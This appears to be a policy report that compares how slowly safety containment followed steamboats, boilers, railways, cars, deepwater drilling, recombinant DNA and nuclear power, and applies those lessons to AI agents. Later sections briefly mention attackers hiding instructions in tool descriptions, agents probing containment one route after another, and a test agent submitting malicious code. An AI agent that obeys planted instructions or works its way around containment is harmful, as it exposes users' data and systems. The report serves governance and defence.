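The firm raises its security spending until one more unit saves exactly one unit of expected loss, which happens when α + d = α√(λθ). Putting this back into the profit gives the best level of deployment:

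α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), if λθ is above 1

α* = μ + θ(1 − λ), if λθ is 1 or less

In the second case, even the first unit of security spending costs at least as much as it saves, so the firm spends nothing on security.

Suppose a firm has μ = 2 and λ = 2, and its AI improves from θ = 0.5 to θ = 2. Before the improvement, λθ is 1, so α* = 2 + 0.5 × (1 − 2) = 1.5. Afterwards, λθ is 4, so α* = 2 + 2 + 1 − 2 × 2 = 1. The value of each unit of deployment, before security and reorganisation costs, rises from 2.5 to 4. But the security burden on each unit rises from 1 to 3, so the firm does best by using the better agent less. The table compares this firm with one where breaches do less damage. Deployment is an index, not a share of the workforce.

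| | Deployment, θ = 0.5 | Deployment, θ = 2 | Profit, θ = 0.5 | Profit, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| λ = 0.71 | 2.15 | 2.62 | 2.30 | 3.42 |

The first firm would make more money by keeping its old AI, while the second gains from upgrading. Choi takes λ to depend on containment measures that change slowly, such as dividing up data and limiting privileges, so investing in them would move a firm from the upper row towards the lower one. Once λ is 1 or less, greater capability never reduces deployment. Containment is therefore a way to use agents more, which is a better argument for a finance director than compliance. However, the two values of λ come from IBM's figures for breach costs in healthcare and retail, and do not measure the effect of any containment project.

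The caution is also temporary. Value rises in proportion to capability, but the security burden rises only with the square root of capability, so deployment at the first firm starts to recover once θ passes 2. By θ = 5, deployment reaches 1.68, which is higher than at the start, even though containment is no better than before.

Whether real firms behave like this depends on the link between capability and access, and Choi acknowledges that no existing dataset measures it. Anthropic admits that it now routinely gives Claude access it would have refused a year earlier, which is one example in the model's favour. McKinsey's figures neither confirm nor refute the model, since it predicts a retreat only where breaches are costly enough. The firm in Choi's model has no rivals, and competition could push a real firm to upgrade when waiting is optimal in the model.

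The firm in this model also counts only its own losses. Choi adds a case in which a breach costs outsiders 1.5 times what it costs the firm. When λ, μ and θ all equal 2, the firm still chooses a deployment of 1. A regulator who could limit deployment but could not make the firm spend more on security would set deployment at zero.

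## How long did protection take to follow earlier technologies?

A firm that counts only its own losses has little reason to protect outsiders until a law forces it to. In several older industries, protection took decades because engineers had to find a safeguard that worked, legislators had to require it, and owners had to install it.

The delay therefore has three parts. The invention lag runs from wide use of a technology to the first working safeguard, the obligation lag from that safeguard to a legal duty to use it, and the adoption lag from that duty to nearly universal use. The invention lag resembles the date lag for agents, except that it starts at wide use, because the first few boilers or cars put very few people at risk.

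### Steamboats

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion came less than a decade later, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology. Most explosions happened at or near docks. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that the boat's drive shaft also ran the pump that fed water to the boilers. The pump stopped when the boat did, but crews kept making steam to save time. The water level could then fall far enough to expose metal to the fire and weaken it.

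Crews knew that low water led to boiler explosions, but not why. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team ran careful experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also made suggestions about water gauges, the quality of iron, and alloys that melt when a boiler overheats. The report appeared in the Institute's journal, but only 500 separate copies were printed. Long extracts were printed in 10,000 copies in 1849, so the findings took 13 years to reach a wide audience.

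Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues count 151 dead, while Invention & Technology's estimate of more than 300 people aboard and 117 survivors implies over 180. Six years earlier, Congress had considered but not passed a bill that addressed the pump problem directly by banning crews from building up steam at a stop when the boiler had too little water.

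The U.S. Congress' 1838 *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required a boiler inspection every six months. The inspector only had to give an opinion on whether the boiler was sound, and the owner paid him $5. Langlois and colleagues conclude that many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and that even a thorough visual inspection was essentially useless without a pressure test.

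In August 1852 the U.S. Congress made the pressure test compulsory for passenger steamers. Inspectors had to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure limit. For a new high-pressure boiler of standard size, the limit was 110 pounds per square inch and the test 165. Boats also needed a water supply that worked whether or not they were moving, and inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach so that no one could hold it down. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) describes how a railway fireman died in 1831 when his engine's boiler exploded. According to reports at the time, he had held the safety valve down because its noise annoyed him.

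The new law cut boiler inspections from two a year to one, but the inspections improved because each boiler now had to pass a test with a numerical standard.

### Did the steamboat laws work?

Langlois and colleagues calculate risk on the western rivers from explosions, deaths and miles travelled by passengers and crew. Combining their yearly figures gives these averages:

| Years | Deaths from boiler explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per year |
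|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 0.20 | 18 |
| 1847–1851 | 0.10 | 163 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.03 | 72 |

Between the first two periods, the risk of death per mile of steamboat travel fell by about half. Deaths still rose ninefold, because passengers travelled about 17 times as many miles in total.

The early improvement came without effective regulation. Boilermakers and engineers gradually improved their machinery, and the number of owners per boat fell, which may have given each owner more reason to train and supervise the crew. In the years just before 1852, many boats also added "doctor pumps", which could feed the boilers while the boat was docked.

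Langlois and colleagues use regression to separate the laws' effects from this trend. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. After the 1852 law, explosions per person-mile were about 65 per cent lower than the other factors in their model would predict, and deaths about 83 per cent lower. Better pumps and gauges, which spread at around the same time, could explain some of that drop. But the law is the better explanation, because the researchers found no statistically significant drop when they tested for a similar one from 1848 or 1850.

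They also projected the explosion rate forward from its trend before the law. The actual rate was 77 per cent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 per cent below it by 1860, because the projected rate was itself falling. The law therefore worked partly by bringing forward improvements that would probably have come later.

The death toll behind the 1852 law is less certain. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the law passed. The figures from Langlois and colleagues imply about 390 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1851 and 1852. Either several hundred people died on other waters, or the total of 700 is too high.

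*Gently Down the Stream* (2002) blames Congress's slow progress on owners' opposition, disagreement about what caused explosions, and above all doubts about whether the federal government had the power to interfere with private property. Better engineering could settle only the disagreement about causes. But by 1852, western owners wanted a new inspection system, partly so that the government would pay for it.

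### Boilers on land

The 1852 law did not cover factories. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* estimated that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water. It called for compulsory inspection because the supervision that most states seemed to require by law amounted to almost nothing. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in 1881, reports 170 explosions, 259 deaths and 555 injuries in 1880, based on figures from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Boilers on land were therefore killing more people each year than western steamboat boilers had before the 1852 law.

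Insurers and manufacturers acted before most legislators did. The Hartford company opened in 1866 and developed its own boiler standards in 1888. Boiler manufacturers adopted them the next year, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. The standards were voluntary, so they did little to protect people working beside a boiler whose owner ignored them.

In March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) reports 58 deaths and 117 injuries, while City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) reports 150 injuries. ASME dates the explosion to March 10, a Friday, but a newspaper report from the time, *Horrible Accident in a Massachusetts Shoe Factory*, places it early on a Monday, which fits the date of March 20 given in other accounts.

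Massachusetts passed a law on the operation and inspection of boilers in 1907, after a disaster at Brockton persuaded legislators to require inspection. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015) quotes a manager at the Hartford company, which insured and inspected boilers. He found no carelessness at Brockton and blamed a defect that was "impossible to discover". His company had an interest in that conclusion, but if he was right, inspection might not have prevented the disaster.

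ASME set up a committee to write a boiler code in 1911 and published the code in 1915. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, railway managers wanted different inspection rules, and John C. Parker, a Philadelphia boiler engineer, denounced what he saw as propaganda for state control of boiler design. Manufacturers had a reason to want one code, because each state could require its own stamp. Brennan quotes an official of the American Uniform Boiler Law Society who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps. State officials founded a National Board in 1919 to enforce the code uniformly.

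Pressure tests were compulsory on passenger steamboats 55 years before Massachusetts passed its law for boilers on land. During those years, people knew how to test a boiler, but the law required testing for only a small minority of boilers.

### Railway brakes

In the 19th century, brakemen stopped freight trains by climbing along the tops of moving cars and turning a hand brake on each one. They also had to go between cars to join them with a link and pin. McDonald writes that people judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost. In 1893, 1 in 9 trainmen suffered an injury and 1 in 115 died at work.

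George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869, but he had trouble persuading railway officials that compressed air could stop a train. His automatic version applies the brakes by itself if the air pressure drops. By 1880, railways had fitted it to 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars in the United States, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*.

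The railways mostly opposed safety laws because of the cost and the expected disruption. Part of the industry eventually came to favour a federal standard because state laws conflicted. In March 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required automatic couplers on cars in interstate traffic and enough braked cars in each train for the engineer to control it without hand brakes.

McDonald gives the deadline as July 1895, but according to an 1893 magazine report he reprints, that date applied to coupler height, and the brakes and automatic couplers were due by January 1898. The regulator then granted extensions until August 1900. The requirement for "enough" braked cars was also open to interpretation. In 1903 a second law set the minimum at 50 per cent of the cars in a train, and the regulator raised it to 75 per cent in 1905 and 85 per cent in 1910.

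McDonald's yearly casualty figures cover trainmen killed or injured while coupling and uncoupling cars, so they measure the effect of the automatic coupler, but not how many brakemen the air brake saved from falling off the roofs of cars. In his figures, coupling deaths fell from 310 in 1893 to 198 in 1908, although the workforce had grown by more than half.

That comparison flatters the law. Deaths dropped from 310 to 181 in the first year alone, long before the deadline, and the number of trainmen also fell by 11 per cent, which suggests that there was less traffic. A fairer test leaves out 1893 and compares the years before full compliance with the years after it:

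| Per 1,000 trainmen per year, while coupling cars | 1894–1899 | 1901–1908 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 1.04 | 0.83 | −21% |
| Injured | 33.4 | 12.2 | −64% |

The couplers clearly worked, but they prevented injuries much better than deaths. Better reporting may have hidden some of the improvement, as the *Railway Age Gazette* suggested in 1910, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two rows, because in the earlier years railways were presumably more likely to leave out a crushed finger than a death.

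### Seat belts and the age of the fleet

Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, more than 30 years after Americans began driving in large numbers. Driving had already become much safer by then. Langlois and colleagues cite National Safety Council figures showing that deaths per million vehicle-miles fell from 0.182 in the mid-1920s to 0.060 in 1957. By 1987 the rate was 0.026, but belts were only one of many changes to cars and roads between 1957 and 1987.

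The United States required seat belts in new cars from the 1968 model year, nine years after Volvo's design appeared. But no state required adults to wear them until New York passed a law in 1984, 16 years later.

A rule for new cars also does nothing for the cars already on the road. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research body linked to US insurers, estimates how long new features take to spread. *New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market* (2012) explains its best case. Americans were buying about 10 million new passenger cars a year and had about 240 million registered vehicles:

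240 million ÷ 10 million a year = 24 years

So even if every new car had a feature from the day the feature was introduced, equipping the whole fleet would take at least 24 years. At that rate, seat belts would have reached nearly every car by about 1992. They probably did so sooner, since cars wore out faster in the 1960s.

Most features start as expensive options on luxury cars and take longer. Work Truck reports HLDI's estimates for two of these features, in years from introduction. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid.

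| Feature | 25% of vehicles | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side airbags | 10 | 15 | 31 |
| Electronic stability control | 16 | 20 | 34 |

Side airbags take about as long to go from 50 to 95 per cent of vehicles as they do to reach the first 50 per cent, because some people keep their old cars for a very long time. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) expects automatic emergency braking to reach 95 per cent of vehicles in 2045, according to Automotive Fleet, though a government mandate could bring that forward. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) reports that some crash-prevention systems are reducing insurance claims, but have had limited effect on crashes overall because they were first available on only a few luxury vehicles.

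### Deepwater Horizon

Steamboats, railways and cars spread before anyone had good protection against their ordinary accidents. Of these cases, deepwater drilling comes closest to an industry moving beyond the containment it had tested.

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and the explosion killed 11 men. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, failed to seal the well. Efforts to activate it afterwards were also difficult, and a representative of Transocean, the rig's owner, took nearly ten days to notice a problem with the preventer's plumbing.

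The staff of the Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that BP's only tested way to stop a deepwater blowout was to drill a relief well, a second well that reaches the first one underground. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes this finding and adds that the government had at most four or five employees in Houston overseeing BP's efforts.

A relief well takes a long time to drill, so engineers had to improvise. Tyagi, Smith and Bourgoyne (2011), in *Analysis of Well Containment and Control Attempts in the Aftermath of the Deepwater Blowout in MC252*, list the main attempts in order:

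1. Containment dome: lower a steel structure over a leak to collect the oil.
2. Top kill: pump heavy drilling fluid into the flowing well to force the oil back down.
3. Capping stack: attach a new set of valves to the top of the well and close them.
4. Static kill: pump heavy fluid into the well once it has stopped flowing.

The dome and the top kill failed before the capping stack stopped the flow on July 15, the 87th day. In Schwartau's terms, the fire on the rig made detection almost immediate, but the response took nearly three months.

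Commission staff praised this improvisation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, government praised for inventive response to oil spill* (2010), but a second staff paper found that industry and government had invested little in spill response and containment over the years. Even working out how much oil was escaping took weeks. The Commission's *Lessons Learned* calls the spill a crisis "on a scale for which companies had not prepared to respond" and says containment technology, among other things, would have to change for deepwater drilling to continue.

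Engineers had a working cap within three months of needing one, so the technology was probably feasible before 2010. The invention lag came more from a lack of preparation than from the difficulty of the engineering. A company that had built and tested a cap in advance would still have had to fit it to a damaged well, but could have skipped much of the trial and error.

### The lags side by side

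The table gives the three lags for each technology. The starting dates are rough because no single year marks the beginning of wide use. They are 1825 for steamboats (when the mileage figures begin), 1850 for railways, 1925 for cars, and about 2000 for deepwater drilling.

| Technology and safeguard | Invention lag | Obligation lag | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers: better design and testing | 11 years, to 1836 | 16 years, to 1852 | About 1 year, for passenger boats |
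| Land boilers: compulsory inspection | Available from steamboats by 1852 | 55 years, to the Massachusetts law of 1907 | Decades; 49 states had adopted parts of the ASME code by about 2001 |
| Railways: air brakes | 19 years, to 1869 | 24 years, to 1893 | 17 years, to the 85% rule of 1910 |
| Cars: three-point belts | 34 years, to 1959 | 9 years, to the 1968 models | Up to about 24 years to fit, longer to wear |
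| Deepwater drilling: capping stack | About 10 years, to 2010 | Not estimated | Not estimated |

Obligation was usually the longest part of the delay where all three parts can be dated. It was the longest for steamboats and railways but the shortest for belts. The steamboat result depends on what counts as a working safeguard. The table dates the first one to 1836, when the Franklin Institute's experiments ended. If the first real safeguard was instead the doctor pump, which became common only just before 1852, nearly all of the delay was invention. For land boilers, the number of states is a poor measure of adoption because a state with few boilers counts as much as an industrial one.

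The adoption lag depended heavily on whether a law covered equipment already in use. A passenger steamboat could not get a licence under the 1852 law until it complied, so old boats had to meet the standard too. The railways also had to refit their existing cars, but the regulator gave them extra time. The seat belt rule covered only new automobiles, so the rest of the fleet changed as owners replaced older ones.

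Disasters prompted both steamboat laws and the Massachusetts boiler law, but many other disasters prompted no law. A bill that followed an explosion on the *Aetna* in 1824 failed in Congress. In 1850 a boiler explosion at a factory on Hague Street in Manhattan killed more than 60 workers and bystanders, and ASME's *George Herman Babcock* notes that regulators did not adopt rules based on the ASME code for another 65 years. No single disaster prompted the railway law. Trainmen mostly died one at a time, and the pressure for the law came from the rising death toll, their unions, and companies tired of conflicting state rules.

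These lags are probably longer than typical, because boilers and deepwater drilling are well known partly for their disasters. The longer a technology goes without protection, the more likely it is to have a disaster that historians notice. Suppose that 80 technologies each go unprotected for 2 years and another 20 for 30 years, and that each unprotected year carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The average lag is 7.6 years, but among the roughly seven technologies that have a disaster, it is around 23 years. A historian who studied only those seven would overstate the average lag threefold. The sample should therefore also include technologies where some containment came early, such as recombinant DNA and nuclear power.

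## When did containment come early, and does the history apply to AI agents?

Recombinant DNA and nuclear power had containment before they came into wide use. Biologists planned containment for dangers nobody had observed, and later relaxed much of it. American power companies put their early reactors inside strong buildings, then ordered reactors so large that the buildings might fail after an accident.

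### Matching barriers to experiments

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Scientists feared that bacteria carrying new combinations of genes might cause disease or disrupt ecosystems. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reports that 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss the risks.

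Nobody had yet put recombinant DNA techniques to practical use when scientists agreed on how to contain the risks. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the conference participants agreed to let most experiments go ahead behind suitable barriers. Scientists were to make containment part of each experiment's design and match its strength to the estimated risk.

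Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses weakened bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory, and DNA carriers that cannot spread to other hosts. If a bacterium gets past the physical barriers, it should die before it can do any harm.

| Risk | Example | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
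| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates fine sprays | Existing strains, until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from warm-blooded animals in bacteria | Gloves, filters, lower air pressure inside the laboratory | Strains much less able to multiply outside |
| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste | Rigorously tested strains that grow only in the laboratory |

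The participants deferred some experiments, such as copying toxin genes or the DNA of highly dangerous pathogens, because no available containment was good enough.

Biologists were still developing the safer, weakened strains when the conference met. Berg and colleagues insisted that researchers test a strain before relying on it, so any delay in developing one also delayed the experiments that needed it.

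The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the recommendations into rules on June 23, 1976, 23 months after the call for a halt. The NIH (1976) announced that the rules covered its own laboratories and everyone it funded. Talbot, an NIH official, explains that the rules assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. The physical levels ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a specially designed one where staff wore full-body protection, according to the NIH. The rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

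The rules came only just in time. Donald Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, recalls that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold" on scientists. He issued the rules before finishing the environmental review that the law appeared to require, because he thought waiting would be worse.

### Why the DNA rules became looser

According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the 1976 rules needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection. Those experts better understood how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K-12, a standard laboratory strain, could become an epidemic pathogen.

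But nobody had written a procedure for changing the rules. Revising them took until January 2, 1979, with public hearings, a lengthy environmental review, two lawsuits and 12 bills in Congress. The new version exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others, and set out how the NIH could keep adjusting the rules or eventually drop them.

Talbot, writing after the revision, still called the risks hypothetical. This makes it hard to judge whether containment succeeded, because we would expect no accidents if the barriers worked, but also if there was little to contain. The drawback is easier to see, since researchers worked for two and a half years under limits that Fredrickson himself considered out of date. He still defends the original caution, arguing that the uncertainty was real.

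### Reactors too large for their containment

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power in the United States. From 1954, a company needed an AEC permit to build a reactor and then an AEC licence to run it.

Early American commercial nuclear plants had a containment building, a large and often dome-shaped structure around the reactor. The worst case designers planned for was the largest cooling pipe breaking in half. *Book Review*, a LessWrong review of the history *Safe Enough?*, explains that the building had to withstand the jump in pressure when the escaping water flashed into steam. Only six sizeable power reactors had started up by 1962, so containment came before wide use.

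The reactors then grew very quickly. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the official history by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. By the late 1960s manufacturers were designing 1,000-megawatt plants.

The larger plants made one kind of accident much more worrying:

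1. A large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes.
2. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel stays radioactive and keeps producing heat.
3. If the emergency cooling also fails, the core melts through the steel vessel that holds it.
4. The molten fuel burns through the concrete floor, or causes an explosion that breaks the building open.

Experts were confident that a small reactor's containment building would hold even if the core melted. Larger reactors gave off more heat after shutdown, and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion. In October 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a core melt could breach containment if the emergency cooling, which floods the core with water, failed. Protecting the public now depended mainly on preventing a melt, and therefore on emergency cooling.

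The AEC had very little evidence that this cooling worked. It had planned a test reactor since the early 1960s, but the project kept falling behind schedule, partly because the AEC moved money from it to a new type of reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran smaller experiments with an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power plant. About 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

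The model differed too much from a real plant to show that a real system would fail, but it did show that the AEC's methods of predicting such an accident were unreliable. The agency had by then depended on those methods for more than three years. It could not quickly improve the safeguard, so in June 1971 it reduced the demand on it by limiting the heat that reactors could generate, which meant that some plants would have to run at lower power.

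### What Three Mile Island showed

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced it to a trickle. About half the core melted.

The containment building was not breached. The reactor held 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131, and fewer than 20 curies escaped from the plant. The building worked even though regulators no longer fully trusted it. They were relying instead on the cooling, which people had largely turned off. One accident does not prove that the 1967 warning was wrong, because the staff flooded the core before all of it had melted.

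Designers had prepared for a broken pipe, but a stuck valve and human error caused this accident. The containment building still worked, because its ability to hold radioactive material didn't depend on anyone predicting how the accident would start. Walker and Wellock add that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants before 1979, but nobody had gathered the information and passed it on.

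In 1986, an explosion at Chernobyl spread radioactive material across parts of Europe. The plant had no containment building, and the operators had switched off its safety systems for a test. The reactor's design was also quite different from Three Mile Island's, so comparing the two accidents doesn't isolate the effect of the building. But Chernobyl does show the danger of running a test without the usual safeguards or a strong outer barrier, and AI developers also risked this combination in their cyber evaluations.

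### Do AI agents meet the same conditions?

Recombinant DNA and early nuclear power had at least four things in common, and AI agents share them only in part.

Few people had to agree on containment. A single conference could bring together many of the leading biologists, and two companies, General Electric and Westinghouse, led the reactor market. A small number of companies also train the most capable AI models, so this condition largely holds inside their laboratories, where most of the known failures of 2026 began. It no longer holds once thousands of customers connect agents to their own systems, and it holds even less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

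People could also picture the hazard in advance, because everyone had heard of epidemics and Hiroshima, even though the particular dangers were uncertain. Agents meet this condition in a general way, since researchers warned about loss of control long before 2026. But developers have no agreed worst case to design against, like the broken pipe. Steamboat explosions were also highly visible and still went without effective regulation for decades, so visibility is not enough by itself.

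The NIH and the AEC could withhold money or permission, which was probably the most important condition for early containment. But the NIH could not bind research it didn't fund, and a federal committee concluded in 1977 that extending the rules to everyone would take a new law. Bills to do this stalled in Congress, so regulators turned to powers they already had.

The AEC had more power but a conflict of interest, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1956 its expert advisers said there was too little information to be sure that a proposed reactor near Detroit and Toledo would be safe. The AEC approved construction anyway by three votes to one, and added the word "conditional" to the permit. Congress did not separate the two roles until 1974. A licensing body can also approve a design that its critics consider uncontained. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why Is the US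 So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons* criticizes the NRC for approving construction of a Wyoming reactor without a containment structure in March 2026.

For agents this condition is mostly missing. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI launched major agent products in 2024 and 2025 without any binding standard written for agents. The companies can refuse permission to their own staff, and OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for research with agents. But as with the AEC in 1956, the organisation judging the risk also wants the project to go ahead.

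Finally, developers had fairly little to lose by waiting. Biologists had no product to sell, and participants at a 1957 industry symposium expected no quick profits from nuclear power for about a decade. This changed for nuclear power when reactor orders rose from 4 in 1965 to 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent but its regulatory staff grew by only 50 per cent, so each employee had nearly five times as much to do.

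Agents are already past that point. Claude Code reportedly reached $1 billion in annualised revenue about six months after its general release, according to Zhang and colleagues. A strict limit on agents would now interrupt a business that people depend on, whereas the 1974 pause mainly delayed experiments.

These two cases suggest that the best opportunity for early containment is inside the developers' laboratories, before customers depend on a model. Someone other than the developer would still need the power to refuse permission. Two cases can't prove which conditions are necessary, however.

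### Faster repairs, faster change

The strongest reason to expect shorter lags for agents is that they are software. Railways had to refit their cars one at a time, but a company can send a fix to all its computers in a day.

Safeguards can follow deployment quickly. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to tools, with no built-in way to check who was connecting. A revision added this check, called authentication, in March 2025, four months later.

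The quick repair closed one gap, but people found others while agents were already using the protocol. In April, researchers described a way for attackers to hide instructions in a tool's description, which an identity check does little to prevent. In July, a critical flaw was disclosed in connecting software with more than 437,000 downloads.

Zhang and colleagues also compare governance delays. They count 14 months from the protocol's launch to the first government framework for agents, in Singapore. Their counts for earlier cases are about six years for SQL injection (a way of attacking databases), seven for mobile apps and four for internet-connected devices. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough because the end points range from checklists to government frameworks. None of the end points is a working safeguard, so the figures are weak evidence about containment.

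A shorter delay can still leave a larger gap if the technology grows faster. The reactors on order in the late 1960s were about five times the size of those with operating experience. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows fivefold in a little over nine months. At that rate, a safety test can quickly become out of date. But megawatts and task lengths measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show that agents are outgrowing their containment faster than reactors did.

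The NIH could loosen its DNA rules because the laboratory bacterium *E. coli* K-12 was much the same organism in 1979 as in 1976, so earlier evidence about it was still useful. Developers replace AI models within weeks or months, so a good record for one model is weaker evidence about the next. A rule for agents should therefore include a procedure for relaxing it, which the NIH lacked in 1976, and one for tightening it when a new model arrives.

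Agents also look for weaknesses, unlike steam and molten fuel. Engineers could estimate the pressure on a containment building and add a safety margin. A fixed margin is less dependable against an agent, which may try one route after another and learn from each attempt.

### Does the same delay allow more harm?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a governance gap of a given length allows much more irreversible harm once AI systems can act. A platform can sometimes remove harmful text or images after publication, but an agent may change files or transfer money before anyone reviews what it did.

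The argument is easier to assess as a product:

irreversible harm = length of the delay × harmful events per month × share that nobody can undo × damage per event

In an invented example, a content generator and an agent each cause 1,000 equally damaging events a month during a 14-month delay in containment. If people can't undo 10 per cent of the generator's events and 50 per cent of the agent's, the generator causes 1,400 events with lasting harm and the agent causes 7,000. The agent's delay would have to shrink to 2.8 months for its total to match the generator's.

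Zhang and colleagues give no measurements of these quantities, so their conclusion is plausible but unproven. Published content can also be hard to undo. They acknowledge that fake intimate images often reappear on other platforms after removal. Some actions by agents can be partly reversed. A company can restore files from a backup and replace stolen passwords, but it cannot make data secret again once an intruder has read it.

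Their argument also compares agents with earlier AI systems, not with boilers or reactors. Irreversibility is a good reason to want faster containment for agents than for chatbots, but it doesn't show that the older technologies were safer, because a boiler explosion is as irreversible as anything an agent has done.

### The small harm so far

A sceptic can reply that agents have done very little harm compared with these technologies. Boiler explosions on America's western rivers killed well over 100 people a year just before the 1852 law. Published accounts of the main agent incidents of 2026 describe stolen data and credentials but no deaths, and even the attack on Hugging Face was over within days.

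This is a strong objection to treating the incidents as disasters on the historical scale. It also supports checking a restriction's drawbacks, as the experience with recombinant DNA suggests. If agents' failures stay this limited, containment that lags deployment by several months may be tolerable for many uses, and the strictest containment should go to the agents that could do the most damage.

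The small amount of harm so far is much weaker evidence about the future. Suppose the 11 nuclear plants operating in the United States in mid-1971 had each run for ten years without a serious accident. By the rule of three, the yearly risk at each plant could still have been as high as 3/110, or about 2.7 per cent. At that rate, 100 plants would have nearly three serious accidents a year.

The record for agents is even harder to extrapolate, because the agents are changing and companies are giving them more access. Some failures have gone unnoticed for months, so there may be harm that hasn't been discovered. The outcome has also sometimes depended on people outside the developer's control. For example, an open-source maintainer refused malicious code from one of AISI's test agents. A less careful maintainer could have accepted it, making the same containment failure much more harmful.

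## How could the gap be tracked over time?

Security teams have measured a similar lag for years, and their results depend heavily on which measure they use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers have used. Verizon, a telecoms company, reports each year how quickly organisations repair them. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's latest study fully fixed 26 per cent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent in 2024. The median time to full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

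*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a different median for the same field, an unchanged 9 days from detection to closure. The two figures could both be accurate, because the 43-day figure probably runs until an organisation has repaired every copy of a flaw, while the 9-day figure covers single copies that have been closed.

A survival curve is more informative because it includes the copies of a flaw that are still open. In 2025, 35 per cent of copies were open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 per cent in 2024. The total number of copies also grew, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, so the number open at day 28 rose about 2.3-fold. Organisations closed more flaws than in any earlier year but still fell further behind. Abbasi concludes that only automation can close the gap, but this deserves more caution than the curve because he works for Qualys, which supplied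 the data and sells tools for this problem.

CISA adds a flaw to its list only when there is a clear remedy, so the list leaves out flaws that nobody yet knows how to fix. That omission would be serious for agents, because those flaws would be the open cases. CISA's approach to reporting is a better model. SecurityWeek notes that federal agencies had to report the status of listed flaws but faced no penalty for missing the deadlines, which gave them less reason to hide delays. In June 2026, CISA (2026) updated its rules to require rapid repair of high-risk flaws while letting agencies defer the rest.

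Aviation is better at measuring failure rates. Airlines and regulators count accidents per million departures, so they can tell whether accidents are rising because flying is more dangerous or because there are more flights. After a serious accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates independently of the regulator that certifies aircraft. Pilots and controllers can also report near misses confidentially to a NASA system. Because these reports are voluntary, their number doesn't show how common a problem is, but they can reveal a hazard before it causes a fatal accident.

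### Five indicators for agents

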